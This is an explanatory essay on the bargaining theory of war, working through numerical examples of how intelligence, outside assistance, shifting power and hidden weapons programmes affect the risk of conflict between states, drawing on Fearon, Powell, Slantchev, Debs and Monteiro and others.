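# Intelligence about rivals, outside assistance and the risk of war, from weapons programmes to frontier AI

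## Why do states fight when a settlement would leave both better off?

States settle most of their quarrels over territory, trade, influence and weapons without fighting. The bargaining theory of war, a part of international relations that uses game theory, tries to explain the exceptions by treating war as a failed negotiation. How the negotiation goes depends a good deal on what each side knows about the other and what help each can expect from third parties. Both have been problems for governments when a rival set out to build nuclear weapons. They are also problems with frontier AI programmes, which are private or state-run projects to build the most capable general AI systems.

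Fighting kills people and wrecks part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever terms the war ends on. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) argues that any account of war between rational states therefore has to explain what stopped them from finding a deal that both preferred. Several familiar explanations do not do this. No world government exists to stop states from fighting, and leaders often do expect to gain more from a war than they lose, but neither fact explains why the two sides didn't settle instead.

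### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, such as a province. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and each loses 10 from the fighting whoever wins. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 50, and B prefers any that leaves it more than 30, which means A gets less than 70. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to war, and these splits make up the bargaining range.

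The range is 20 wide because the two sides save 20 between them by not fighting. If the prize is scaled to 1, p is A's chance of winning, and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. A deal is still possible when the balance of power is lopsided. If A's chance rises to 0.8, the range moves up to 70–90 and B has to settle for less. Costs count relative to the stakes, so the same casualties produce a narrower range when the prize is enormous. Lin-Greenberg's MIT lecture slides, *Emerging Technology + International Security*, apply the same arithmetic to a lawsuit. One driver sues another for $40,000 with a 60 per cent chance of winning, and each would pay $10,000 in legal costs. Any settlement between $14,000 and $34,000 is better for both than going to court.

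The deal's position in the range depends on who can make the last firm offer. If A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand, then in equilibrium it demands 70 and B accepts any demand up to 70. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs. B might threaten to fight unless it keeps 40, but the threat is empty because, facing a demand of 69, B would get 31 by giving in and 30 by fighting.

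All this assumes that the two sides can divide the prize. Some prizes look indivisible, such as the Spanish throne, Fearon's example, which was the immediate issue in the Franco-Prussian war. He doubted that such cases explain much, since states can usually add money or concessions elsewhere to even out a deal. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) goes further and argues that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a settlement. If only one side can have the province, the two could draw lots for it, with a 60% chance for A and a 40% chance for B. The draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, more than the 50 and 30 they expect from war. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw may break its promise to hand the province over.

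### Secrets, and reasons to lie about them

A range of settlements that both sides prefer to war can exist without either being able to find it. Each government has private information, which is what it knows about its own forces, plans, allies and tolerance for losses that the other does not. Suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.8, while B puts its own chance at 0.6. A then demands at least 70, but B will concede no more than 50. No split satisfies both, even though there is only one true probability and so a range 20 wide exists somewhere.

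War can also result when a state is unsure how much damage fighting would do to its rival. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100 and agree that A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, but A does not know whether the war would do B damage worth 10 or 30. B would accept demands up to 70 in the first case and up to 90 in the second. If A demands 70, it gets 70 for certain. If it demands 90, it gets either 90 or a war worth 50 to it. When A puts the chance of the higher damage at 0.7, demanding 90 brings 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78 on average, so A makes the larger demand and knowingly runs a 30 per cent risk of war. This is the risk–return trade-off, and the effect of a noisy signal about B on it is less obvious than it looks.

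B cannot credibly tell A how much war would cost it, because B wants A to think those costs are low whatever they really are. Fearon proves that when B's announcements are costless, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, provided A does not choose its demands at random. A costly signal is more credible because a bluffer would hesitate to send it. Mobilising troops is one such signal, but it is also a step towards war.

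Fearon relies on historical examples rather than a statistical test, but the examples are good ones. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning changed little in Berlin. In 1904 Russian leaders thought that they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff rated his chances as fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had a much better intelligence service and knew where the Russians in Northeast Asia were weak. It could not use that knowledge to correct Russian overconfidence or win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

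The risk of war also depends on what the secret is about. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, survey the formal literature and distinguish secrets about the costs of war from secrets about strength. If only the costs are secret, a mediator can propose a split in proportion to strength, here 60 to 40, and both A and B will prefer it to war whatever their costs. If strength is secret, that solution may not work, because a strong side will insist on a large share and a weak side will pose as a strong one. Unless war is costly enough relative to the uncertainty, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

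### When power is about to shift

States can go to war even when both know the odds and the costs, because a deal that both like today may give one of them a reason to break it tomorrow. This is called a commitment problem.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 a year for two years. A war this year settles who holds it in both years, while a war next year settles only who holds it in the second. Each side again loses 10 by fighting. A's chance of winning is 0.7 today, so attacking now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to A. Whether A can do better by waiting depends on how far its chance of winning will fall.

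If A's chance of winning will be 0.3 next year, B could fight then and expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60. A can therefore keep at most 40 of the second year's prize. B, which is still weak this year, can also offer A all of the first year's prize. Peace can bring A up to 140, more than the 130 it expects from attacking, so a deal is possible.

If A's chance of winning will be 0.1 next year, war that year would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 to B, so A can keep at most 20 of that year's prize. Even if B gives up this year's whole prize, peace brings A no more than 100 + 20 = 120. A attacks because it expects more than that from war now.

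War leaves A with an expected 130 and B with 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50, a total of 180, while peace would leave them 200 to share. Both would gladly sign a contract that gave A 140 and B 60. But to honour it, B would have to hand over 40 in the second year and keep 60, when it could get 80 by fighting. A can work this out too, so B's promise would not reassure A even if B were sincere.

Under Powell's general condition, war follows when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what peace saves, here 200 − 130 − 50 = 20. The shift is the growth in what the rising side can secure by force. In the bad case, B's figure rises from 50 today to 80 next year, a shift of 30, which exceeds the surplus. In the mild case it rises to 60, and a shift of 10 leaves room for a deal. The dividing line in this example is where A's chance of winning next year is 0.2. Powell also considers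 a rivalry with no end date, in which war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. If that fraction is a fifth and both sides are very patient, a drop of more than 0.25 in the declining side's chance of winning is enough for war.

B could avoid war by giving up some of its future strength. States do sometimes create demilitarised zones or abandon arms programmes for this reason, and Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states do not always do so. In the example, B need only hold back enough to keep A's future chance above 0.2. But A has to be able to see that B has held back and to trust that B cannot quickly start again.

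Powell objects to explanations of war that rest on private information alone. In the standard versions, states would never fight if they all had complete information. He thinks this gets the 1930s wrong, because Britain began the decade unsure of Hitler's aims and became more willing to fight as it learned about them. Powell admits that this is a judgement about a counterfactual, and that the evidence before the summer of 1940 is also consistent with Germany having misread British resolve. If he is right, better knowledge can prevent wars caused by misjudgement but not those caused by shifting power, which it may even make more likely.

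### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A's attack in the two-year example is preventive, meaning that A attacks now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Levy's *Preventive War* lists the fear of losing bargaining leverage among the motives for such attacks. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it expects no invasion. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but reads 1914 more cautiously. Although German leaders feared Russia's growing army, they also hoped at first that Russia would back down. Their fear made them willing to take a risk, but it probably did not cause the war by itself.

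A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes its rival is about to strike. The decision plays out over days or weeks, and the motive is the advantage of moving first. In the earlier example of a single prize of 100, suppose that A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A then needs at least 65 to refrain from attacking. B, whose first strike would succeed with probability 0.55, will let A have no more than 55, so no division restrains both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large, and he finds no leader reasoning this way even in July 1914. More often, they narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which leaves less room for other mistakes. Baliga and Sjöström describe a worse case, in which nearly everyone prefers peace but each side sees a small chance that the other will attack regardless. The most fearful states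 attack because of that chance, slightly less fearful states attack because they expect this, and under some conditions every state ends up attacking.

Pre-emptive attacks target forces that already exist, while preventive attacks target forces or weapons still in development, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, which takes the distinction from Levy. An attack on a half-built weapons programme is therefore normally preventive, even if the attacker's government says the danger is imminent.

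### Where intelligence and outside assistance enter

Intelligence is what a state finds out about a rival's strength, costs or plans, usually against the rival's wishes. Outside assistance is arms, money, technology, intelligence or a promise of support that a third party (the patron) gives to one side (its protégé). Each affects particular numbers in the examples above.

| Quantity | What intelligence does | What outside assistance does | Effect in the examples |
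|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Moves A's estimate of B's strength or costs | A secret promise to B adds something A does not know | The true range stays at 50–70, but A may demand too much |
| Chance of winning | Helps a side plan its attack or defence | Arms for B cut A's chance from 0.6 to 0.5 | The range moves to 40–60 |
| Costs of war | Little direct effect | A patron pays B's war costs, 10 down to 0 | The range shrinks to 50–60 |
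| Size of the power shift | Moves A's forecast of B's growth | Technology for B cuts A's future chance from 0.3 to 0.1 | A deal turns into an attack |

Intelligence mainly changes what states believe, but it can also improve a state's odds in battle, as it did for Japan in 1904. Assistance can change all four quantities at once, and its timing matters as much as its size. Arms that reach B today improve B's terms in a settlement, provided A knows about them, but arms that everyone expects next year give A a reason to attack before they arrive. Fearon counts the intentions of third states among the things that governments keep private, so a patron's promise can also widen the disagreement about who would win.

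A state that knows a rival is watching it has a reason to be unpredictable. It can do this with a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. For example, suppose a raider can cross a border by a north pass or a south pass, and the defender can guard only one. An unguarded crossing gains the raider 2 in the north or 1 in the south, and the defender loses the same amount. A guarded crossing gains nothing. If the defender always guarded the same pass, the raider would always use the other. In equilibrium, the defender guards the north two thirds of the time and the raider goes north one third of the time. The raider then gains 2/3 on average by either route (2 × 1/3 in the north, 1 × 2/3 in the south), so it cannot do better by favouring one. The defender likewise loses 2/3 on average whichever pass it guards. Models of secret weapons programmes apply this reasoning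 to a state that may be building weapons and an observer that may attack.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats each state as a single actor. Powell drops that assumption and shows that a ruling faction may refuse a deal that the country as a whole would welcome. If winning a war makes the faction more likely to stay in power, it may prefer a large share of what is left after a war to a smaller share of the larger total available without one.

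It also treats states as rational, but Fearon himself noted evidence that fits this assumption poorly. A rational government that met unexpected firmness should sometimes conclude that its rival is stronger than it thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in a crisis, though they often revise their views of a rival's resolve. Misjudgement may therefore explain more disagreements about strength than secret information does. If so, better intelligence will help only if leaders are willing to believe it.

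The model also simplifies by using exact figures, such as 100, 10 and 0.6, and assuming that each side knows how the other values each outcome. No government has such figures, least of all for a weapon that nobody has used. A higher cost of war widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, but it does not necessarily make war less likely. Baliga and Sjöström analyse a game in which each side can try to seize disputed ground and make its own retreat impossible, with war if both succeed. When war becomes more costly, a side that faces such a seizure concedes more. Seizing the ground therefore becomes more attractive, so both sides try it more often and war becomes more likely.

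Finally, the model treats war as a single lottery that ends the dispute. Real wars drag on and can stop before either side has won, and the two sides learn about each other as they fight. Powell cites Fearon's later work on civil wars, where after a few years both sides know each other's strength and tactics well but keep fighting. The model also assumes that keeping the peace costs nothing. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war, and that the country might have to consider whether it had a duty to start one "at the most propitious moment". Powell builds a separate model around that letter, in which a state can attack a rival it is able to deter because deterring it for ever costs more than fighting it once.

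## Does knowing more about a rival's strength make a settlement more likely?

Better intelligence sometimes makes war less likely by correcting the misjudgements that can lead states to fight. But a state that thinks its rival is weak will also ask for more in a settlement, and it may be wrong about the weakness.

### One offer to a rival of unknown strength

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A would win a war with probability 0.7 if B is weak and 0.4 if B is strong. B knows whether it is weak or strong, but A does not. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

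A weak B expects 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from fighting, so it accepts an offer of 20. A strong B expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 and refuses anything less. If A offers 50, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A keeps 50. If A offers 20, it keeps 80 when B is weak, but when B is strong the two go to war and A expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30.

Let s be the chance that B is strong. The low offer brings A 80(1 − s) + 30s = 80 − 50s on average, which is more than 50 whenever s is below 0.6. This is the same risk–return trade-off as before, except that B's strength is hidden instead of the cost of war. At s = 0.5, A makes the low offer, expects 55 and ends up at war half the time. At s = 0.7, the low offer would bring only 45, so A offers 50 and there is no war.

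Suppose A now has a spy whose report on B is right 80 per cent of the time. In 100 crises where A initially thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, B is strong in 50. The spy correctly reports "strong" in 40 of those, and A, now 80 per cent sure that B is strong, offers 50. In the other 10, the spy wrongly reports "weak", A offers 20, and B fights. War occurs only in those 10 crises, so the intelligence has cut its probability from 0.5 to 0.1.

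The same spy makes war more likely if A starts by thinking B is strong with probability 0.7. Out of 100 crises, B is weak in 30, and the spy reports this correctly in 24. The spy also wrongly reports "weak" in 14 of the 70 crises in which B is strong. After a "weak" report, the chance that B is strong is therefore 14 in 38, or 0.37. That is low enough for A to offer 20, so the 14 false reports lead to 14 wars, compared with none without the spy.

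| Accuracy of the report | Probability of war if A starts at s = 0.5 | Probability of war if A starts at s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 65% | 0.175 | 0.245 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 95% | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

When the spy is 55 per cent reliable, A ignores its reports, because none of them would change A's offer. A cautious A faces the highest risk of war when the spy is just reliable enough to act on, which here means just under 61 per cent. The risk jumps from zero to about 0.27 at that point, then falls as the reports improve.

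These figures are illustrative, and no government could estimate the odds about a rival so exactly, but the logic doesn't depend on them. Intelligence can only make a state more cautious if it would otherwise have taken the risk, and can only make it less cautious if it would otherwise have avoided the risk.

A would pay for the spy in either case, so its own gains don't show which of these is happening. When A starts at 0.5, the spy raises A's average return from 55 to 60 and B's from 35 to 38, because the two sides waste less on fighting. When A starts at 0.7, the spy raises A's return from 50 to 54.4 but lowers B's from 50 to 42.8.

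All of this concerns how strong a rival is. When the observer doesn't know whether a weapon exists at all, it is choosing between attack and restraint, and the calculation is different.

### When no negotiation can guarantee peace

In the example, A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Real negotiators haggle, call in mediators and walk out, and a small change in who can propose what can overturn a model's result. Fey and Ramsay therefore looked for results that hold under any procedure, provided either side can always reject a settlement and fight (*Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, 2011).

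The argument relies on a theorem called the revelation principle. Any equilibrium outcome of a negotiation, however complicated, can also be reached in a simpler one where each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. So if no truthful negotiation of this kind can guarantee peace, no real negotiation can either.

If war never happens, what a state gets depends only on what it reports, so it will report whatever brings the best terms, true or not. It must therefore expect the same settlement whether it is strong or weak. Peace is guaranteed only if one set of terms is good enough for the strongest possible version of each side.

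If the odds of victory are common knowledge and only the costs of war are secret, a split in proportion to strength always meets this condition. Fey and Ramsay's historical example is Britain in the 1930s, which knew more about German armaments than about Hitler's aims. They also discuss a bargaining game by Leventoğlu and Tarar that has a peaceful equilibrium even though either side may start a war in any round, so secrecy about costs need not produce a risk–return trade-off. In such a peace, more determined states do no better than less determined ones, because any negotiation in which they expect to do better carries some probability of war.

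Secrecy about strength is a greater obstacle to peace than secrecy about willingness to fight. Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight, but they did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. A simple test for such cases is to add up what each side would expect to gain from war if it were as strong as its rival thinks possible. If the total is more than the value of what is in dispute, no procedure can guarantee peace.

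In the two-type example, A has no private information, and s is the chance that B is strong. At s = 0.5, A expects 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 45 from war, and a strong B expects 50. Together they expect 95 from a prize of 100, so a fixed split of 48 for A and 52 for B would be better than war for everyone. But if A can make a final offer, it will not propose this split, because it expects 55 from its low offer. At s = 0.2, A expects 54 from war, which raises the total to 104, and no mediator can find terms that rule out war. This is true whenever s is below 1/3, because the total then exceeds 100. At s = 0.2, a third party could rule out war by adding 4 to the prize. Fey and Ramsay prove that an outside subsidy large enough to cover the gap always makes a peaceful procedure possible.

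Seen this way, the spy can do damage even when A initially puts the chance of a strong B at 0.5. Before any report arrives, A and B could both accept the 48–52 split. After a "weak" report, A lowers that chance to 0.2 and wants at least 54, so no fixed split will work. Fey and Ramsay's theorems do not settle what more complex procedures could achieve here, because they assume that one side's private information reveals nothing about the other's, and a spy's report does. Intelligence prevents wars if A would otherwise have issued a reckless ultimatum, but it may cause them if a mediator would otherwise have found a fixed split that both sides would accept.

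The theorems also show only whether war can be ruled out altogether. Where it can't, the risk could be 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

### When states choose how strong to be

Governments choose how much to arm and how hard to spy, but the example has so far treated B's strength as fixed, with A trying to discover it. Arena and Wolford published a model in 2012 in which states make both choices, and the example can be extended in the same way.

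B starts out weak but can secretly become strong by spending 6. If A were sure that B would arm, it would offer 50, and B would do better to stay weak, saving the 6 and still collecting the 50. If A were sure that B would stay weak, it would offer 20, and B would do better to arm and fight, which would leave it with 50 − 6 = 44. Since B would gain by departing from whichever plan A expected, it has to use a mixed strategy. In equilibrium, B arms 60 per cent of the time and A offers 50 80 per cent of the time and 20 otherwise. War breaks out when B arms and A offers 20, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

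*Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) shows that, in a large class of models, states create uncertainty about their own strength even when they start with no private information. Earlier accounts took this uncertainty as given. In these models, two states invest in military capacity and then bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other guessing about how much capacity it has, even though this creates a risk of war. A government that wanted to remove the uncertainty would therefore have to give up an advantage.

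If A now gets the 80 per cent spy, B arms more often, about 86 per cent of the time. A offers 50 after every "strong" report and after three quarters of the "weak" ones. The chance of war falls from 12 per cent to about 4 per cent, but neither side is better off. A still averages 50 and B 44, because the extra arms use up everything they gain from fighting less.

The result changes if arming is expensive. Suppose arming costs B 27, so that B is left with only 23 even if it arms successfully. Without a spy, B still arms 60 per cent of the time, A offers 50 only 10 per cent of the time, and they fight 54 per cent of the time. With the spy, B arms only 27 per cent of the time, the chance of war falls to about 16 per cent, and A's average return rises from 50 to 66.

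The difference comes from whether A believes a report that B is weak. When arms are cheap, B arms so often that A doubts even a report of weakness, and the spy's main effect is to make B arm more. When arms are expensive, A can usually believe the report, and B often decides that arming isn't worth it. These numbers come from the example, not from Arena and Wolford, but the example shows why the 0.5 and 0.7 in the earlier calculation can't be treated as fixed: a rival that expects to be watched may change how much it arms.

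### Why a strong state might pretend to be weak

A weak state has an obvious reason to look strong. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* cautiously repeats a story that the Soviet Union supposedly had the same fighter planes circle back over a military parade. Strong states sometimes try to look weak, which is harder to explain because looking weak invites worse terms.

China hid its strength in Korea in 1950. American-led United Nations forces were advancing north, and China wanted to stop them from unifying the country. It issued warnings, but sent some through a diplomatic channel that Washington was known to distrust, and it took none of the visible steps that would have backed them up. Meanwhile Chinese armies crossed into Korea by mountain roads. They hid their men, animals and equipment by day, and troops who had to march in daylight had orders to freeze when aircraft appeared.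 In late November the American command estimated that it faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers", when there were over 300,000. General MacArthur attacked on 24 November, and a mass Chinese counter-attack defeated his offensive.

The strategist Thomas Schelling found this puzzling, because an early and conspicuous entry in force might have persuaded the UN command to stop. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) explains the choice by adding a step to the usual bargaining model, in which the other side can mobilise further after refusing a demand and before fighting. A state that proves its strength may win better terms, but if the bargaining fails, it will face a better-prepared rival.

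In a hypothetical example, a state makes a demand over a prize worth 100, and war would cost each side 10. The state's chance of beating an unprepared rival is 0.8 if the state is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. The rival can spend another 10 on mobilising, which cuts these chances to 0.6 and 0.35. Mobilising saves the rival an expected 20 against a strong state but only 5 against a weak one, so it is worthwhile only if the rival thinks the chance of facing a strong state is above one third.

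Suppose that chance is one half at the start. In an equilibrium of Slantchev's model, a weak state demands 63 and gets it. A strong state can demand 80, which reveals its strength. The rival then mobilises and fights with probability 0.56, and otherwise concedes. Demanding 80 is therefore worth 63 on average to the strong state, the same as it would get by pretending to be weak. It pretends half the time, which is just often enough to leave the rival unsure whether to mobilise after a demand of 63.

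Slantchev finds that a strong state feigns weakness less often when surprise is worth more. If its chance of beating an unprepared rival rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the rival has more to lose by being caught out. The rival therefore mobilises once the chance of a strong opponent passes one fifth, and the strong state can feign weakness only a quarter of the time. In other cases, especially when war would bring only small losses, the strong state would rather fight an unprepared rival than settle for the modest terms it demands, so it makes the demand partly in the hope that the rival will refuse.

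Slantchev uses the same reasoning to explain secret defensive alliances. A secret ally does not deter an attacker, but the attacker will not have prepared for it.

An observer therefore cannot safely conclude that a rival is weak just because it has passed up a chance to show its strength. Deception also makes it harder for the deceiver to judge its rival. If A has worked hard to make B confident, A cannot infer from B's confidence whether B is strong. A may dismiss B's preparations as the product of its own trick, and both sides then enter the crisis expecting to win.

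Slantchev admits that his account of 1950 is stylised. It leaves out Chinese and American domestic politics. By the time Mao decided to intervene, China may also have been unable to deter the United States without open Soviet support. The case fits the model, but it does not show that Chinese leaders reasoned this way.

### Conceal or reveal

Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues from historical examples that soldiers and leaders have found many credible ways to reveal their capabilities without giving up much. If he is right, states that stay silent about their strength often do so by choice, more for reasons of military strategy than because they would struggle to be believed.

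A state's willingness to reveal information depends on what the rival could do with it. A large tank army remains useful after the enemy has counted the tanks, but a gap in the enemy's defences does not, because the enemy will close it once they hear of it. A government that has discovered such a gap can't easily use it as leverage in negotiations, so it is tempted to keep it secret for an attack. Japan had this problem with its war plan in 1904. Openness carries the same risk in arms control, where an inspection can expose more than the agreement requires.

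Secret capabilities are therefore bad for bargaining, because they change the real balance of power without changing the terms on offer and are worth most to their owner if there is a war.

### Reconnaissance satellites

Satellites are an unusual test of this question because states can use them to spy openly. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, argues that military satellites gave the United States and the Soviet Union unprecedented amounts of information about each other and ended the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence.

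Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, asked whether states with reconnaissance satellites fight less. They looked at militarised disputes with high casualties between pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. A pair was significantly less likely to have such a dispute if either the potential aggressor or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, they add that the finding holds after they account for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

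They argue that a state that knows it is visible from orbit cannot count on surprise, so it has less reason to attack and its neighbours have less reason to strike first out of fear. They also argue that although satellites help an attacker, both sides can take this advantage into account when they negotiate, because both know about it and a rival cannot easily remove it without starting a war. An advantage that depends on a spy's secret is harder to negotiate over, because revealing the secret destroys the advantage.

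This is the best statistical evidence here that openness about military forces is associated with peace, but states did not acquire satellites at random. *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes* notes that only two countries had them for most of the Cold War. Those two had strong reasons to avoid a major war even without satellites, and controlling for national power may not remove the effect of their nuclear weapons. Statistical significance also doesn't measure how many wars satellites prevented. The paper predicts that good commercial images will reduce conflict further, but only about a decade of its data covers the period when they were widely available.

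Access to satellite images has not always prevented states from starting wars. Iraq was buying French images when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, though this does not contradict the statistical result, since Iraq had no reconnaissance satellites of its own. Russia has had such satellites since Soviet times and still invaded Ukraine in 2022. In that war, satellites helped the defender after deterrence had failed. Gartzke and Early write that Ukrainian soldiers already know where Russia is preparing to strike, which helps them defend themselves and take the initiative.

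The study is also about knowledge from satellite photographs of troops, ships and missile sites, and both sides know roughly what a satellite can see. The spy in the two-type example, by contrast, gives A a private and possibly false opinion about how a war would go. Early and Gartzke's result is a reason to favour mutual, visible observation of forces, but it doesn't show whether a government that secretly learns more about a rival will settle more often.

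### When a leader's own agencies know more

The analysis so far has assumed that A is a single actor that knows its own strength. In practice, leaders learn about their own armed forces and the enemy's from agencies that may have different goals from the leaders'. *War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis, 2021), an early draft, examines what happens when the agency is keener on war than the leader.

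We can apply the earlier figures to his model, this time with uncertainty about A's strength. A may be strong, with a 0.7 probability of beating B; middling, with a 0.4 probability; or so weak that it would certainly lose. B and A's intelligence agency know which is true, but A's leader does not. With good information, the leader would demand 80, 50 or 10 respectively, and B would accept each demand.

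Suppose the agency values a military victory twice as much as the leader does but weighs the costs of war equally. If A is bound to lose, the agency wants peace too and reports honestly. If A is middling, the agency values war at 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70 and the peaceful settlement at only 50. It therefore reports that A is strong, the leader demands 80, and B fights.

The leader knows what the agency is like and can work out that "strong" may mean "middling", but this does not always prevent war. If strong and middling are equally likely, demanding 80 brings the leader 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55 on average, while the safe demand brings 50. The leader therefore knowingly risks war by demanding 80, and war follows whenever A is middling. If the chance that A is strong were below 0.4, the leader would disregard the agency's claim and demand 50. This would avoid war, but A would give up 30 whenever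 it was strong.

If the intelligence agency wants exactly what the leader wants, honest reporting is an equilibrium and there is no war. More accurate sensors or better-placed spies would not produce this outcome when the agency is biased, because it already knows the truth.

Davis assumes that B's leader knows A's strength better than A's own leader does. He calls this implausible and uses it only to show that a leader's ignorance of their own side's strength can cause a war by itself. He does not test the model on data, and his one case, President Trump's relations with his foreign policy advisers in his first term, is labelled a speculative example. The model also leaves out flattery. In Davis's game, an agency that shares the leader's preferences has no reason to lie, but a real official may tell a leader who wants war that it will be easy, just to keep the job.

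## What happens when a state may be building a decisive weapon in secret?

In the bargaining examples so far, the doubt was about how well existing armed forces would fight. With a weapons programme, the target chooses whether to shift the balance of power, and the observer may not notice. By the time the observer is sure, the weapon may be finished and an attack may no longer make sense.

### If the observer can see the programme

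Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model this choice over two periods. The target first decides in secret whether to invest in a weapon. The observer then receives a signal that may reveal an investment but never falsely indicates one. The observer either attacks or offers a settlement. If it does not attack, a target that invested has the weapon in the second period and can insist on better terms.

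An example with invented numbers shows why visibility keeps the peace. The target would lose 4 by building a weapon and gain terms worth 40 by finishing it. The observer would lose 50 if the weapon were finished, but only 10 by attacking to stop the programme. If the observer sees every programme, it will attack any that the target starts, so the target would lose 4 and gain nothing by building. The target therefore doesn't build, and the observer has no reason to attack.

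In the earlier two-year example, A attacked even though it knew everything, because B was going to grow stronger whatever either side did. Here B can avoid the attack by not growing stronger. Peace also holds if the weapon isn't worth its cost to the target, or if an attack would hurt the observer more than the weapon would. In that last case, the target may build the weapon, and the observer accepts it and concedes more.

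An attack without proof can happen only when the weapon is worth building, the attack is worth making and the target has a good enough chance of hiding its work. If the observer detects a secret programme with probability d, the target expects to gain (1 − d) × 40 from building, minus the 4 it spends. The threat of attack alone therefore deters the target only if d is at least 0.9.

### If the target can hide it

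If the observer sees nothing at all, neither side wants to be predictable, as in the earlier example of secret arming. The observer would attack a target that was certain to build the weapon, and a target that was certain not to be attacked could finish building it. Both sides therefore use mixed strategies.

Waiting costs the observer 50 times the chance that the target is building, and attacking costs it 10. The two are equal when that chance is 0.2. For the target, building pays exactly its cost when 40 times the chance of escaping attack equals 4. In equilibrium, then, the target builds with probability 0.2 and the observer attacks with probability 0.9. Out of 100 such encounters:

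| Result | Attack costs the observer 10 | Attack costs the observer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a target that is building | 18 | 9 |
| Attack on a target that is not building | 72 | 81 |
| Finished weapon | 2 | 1 |
| No weapon and no attack | 8 | 9 |

When an attack costs 10, 80 per cent of attacks hit a state that was not building the weapon. Halving the cost raises that share to 90 per cent. The observer is then willing to attack on a weaker suspicion, so the target builds only half as often. But the observer attacks as often as before, because the target would go back to building if attacks became rarer.

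In this example the observer attacks suspected programmes nine times in ten, which no real government does. The rate is that high because success is worth ten times what building costs. If building cost 20, the observer would attack only half the time, but 80 per cent of attacks would still be mistaken, because that share depends only on the observer's own costs.

The target gains nothing from being able to hide. Its one-in-ten chance of gaining 40 is worth 4 on average, which only offsets the 4 it spends, and it also suffers attacks when it is innocent. It would be better off if it could prove that it was not building.

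Without detection, Debs and Monteiro's formulas reduce to the same two ratios, but their model differs in two ways. First, the weapon moves a fixed amount from the observer to the target, so the target gains exactly what the observer loses. Second, the cost of attack is the two sides' combined cost of war, because the observer makes the offers and, if it doesn't attack, keeps everything both sides save by avoiding war.

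### Why more effective attacks are more often mistaken

Debs and Monteiro claim that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming. A war is more effective the longer it prevents the target from trying again, a factor they add in a version of their model with no final period.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 a year, and a finished weapon would move 20 a year to the target. An attack would cost the two sides a combined 30, and the programme costs 18. Each side values next year's gains at 90 per cent of this year's, and the observer still cannot see the programme. Under their formula, the target builds 42 per cent of the time if an attack keeps it from building for only one year, and 5 per cent of the time if an attack does so for five years. In both cases, the observer attacks with probability 0.9 in any year when the target is free to build. The share of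 attacks that are mistaken therefore rises from 58 to 95 per cent.

The claim is about the share of attacks that are mistaken, and the number of mistaken attacks can fall even as that share rises. After an attack that sets a programme back five years, the observer has to decide whether to attack less often, so it makes fewer attacks over a decade, including fewer mistaken ones. A government that has just acquired a better way of destroying weapons programmes should still expect its next attack to be harder to justify afterwards, because the threat of attack will have deterred most of the states that would otherwise have been building weapons.

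### Progress by chance, discovery by chance

In Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), the uncertainty comes from engineering. A programme has to get through an early stage and a late stage, and a year's work may or may not be enough to clear either. The observer knows that the target is trying but not how far it has got. Each year the observer either learns the true stage or learns nothing. Coe's *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012) contains an early version of the model. He sees an advantage in having the uncertainty come from engineering, because other models have governments randomise, and he is unsure how realistic that is.

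The main results are for cases without a non-proliferation deal, where the observer gives no reward for restraint and so the target always keeps working. This differs greatly from Debs and Monteiro's model, in which the target stops if it expects to be caught. The observer usually leaves an early programme alone, because an attack would bring the harm of war immediately to remove a danger that is probably years away.

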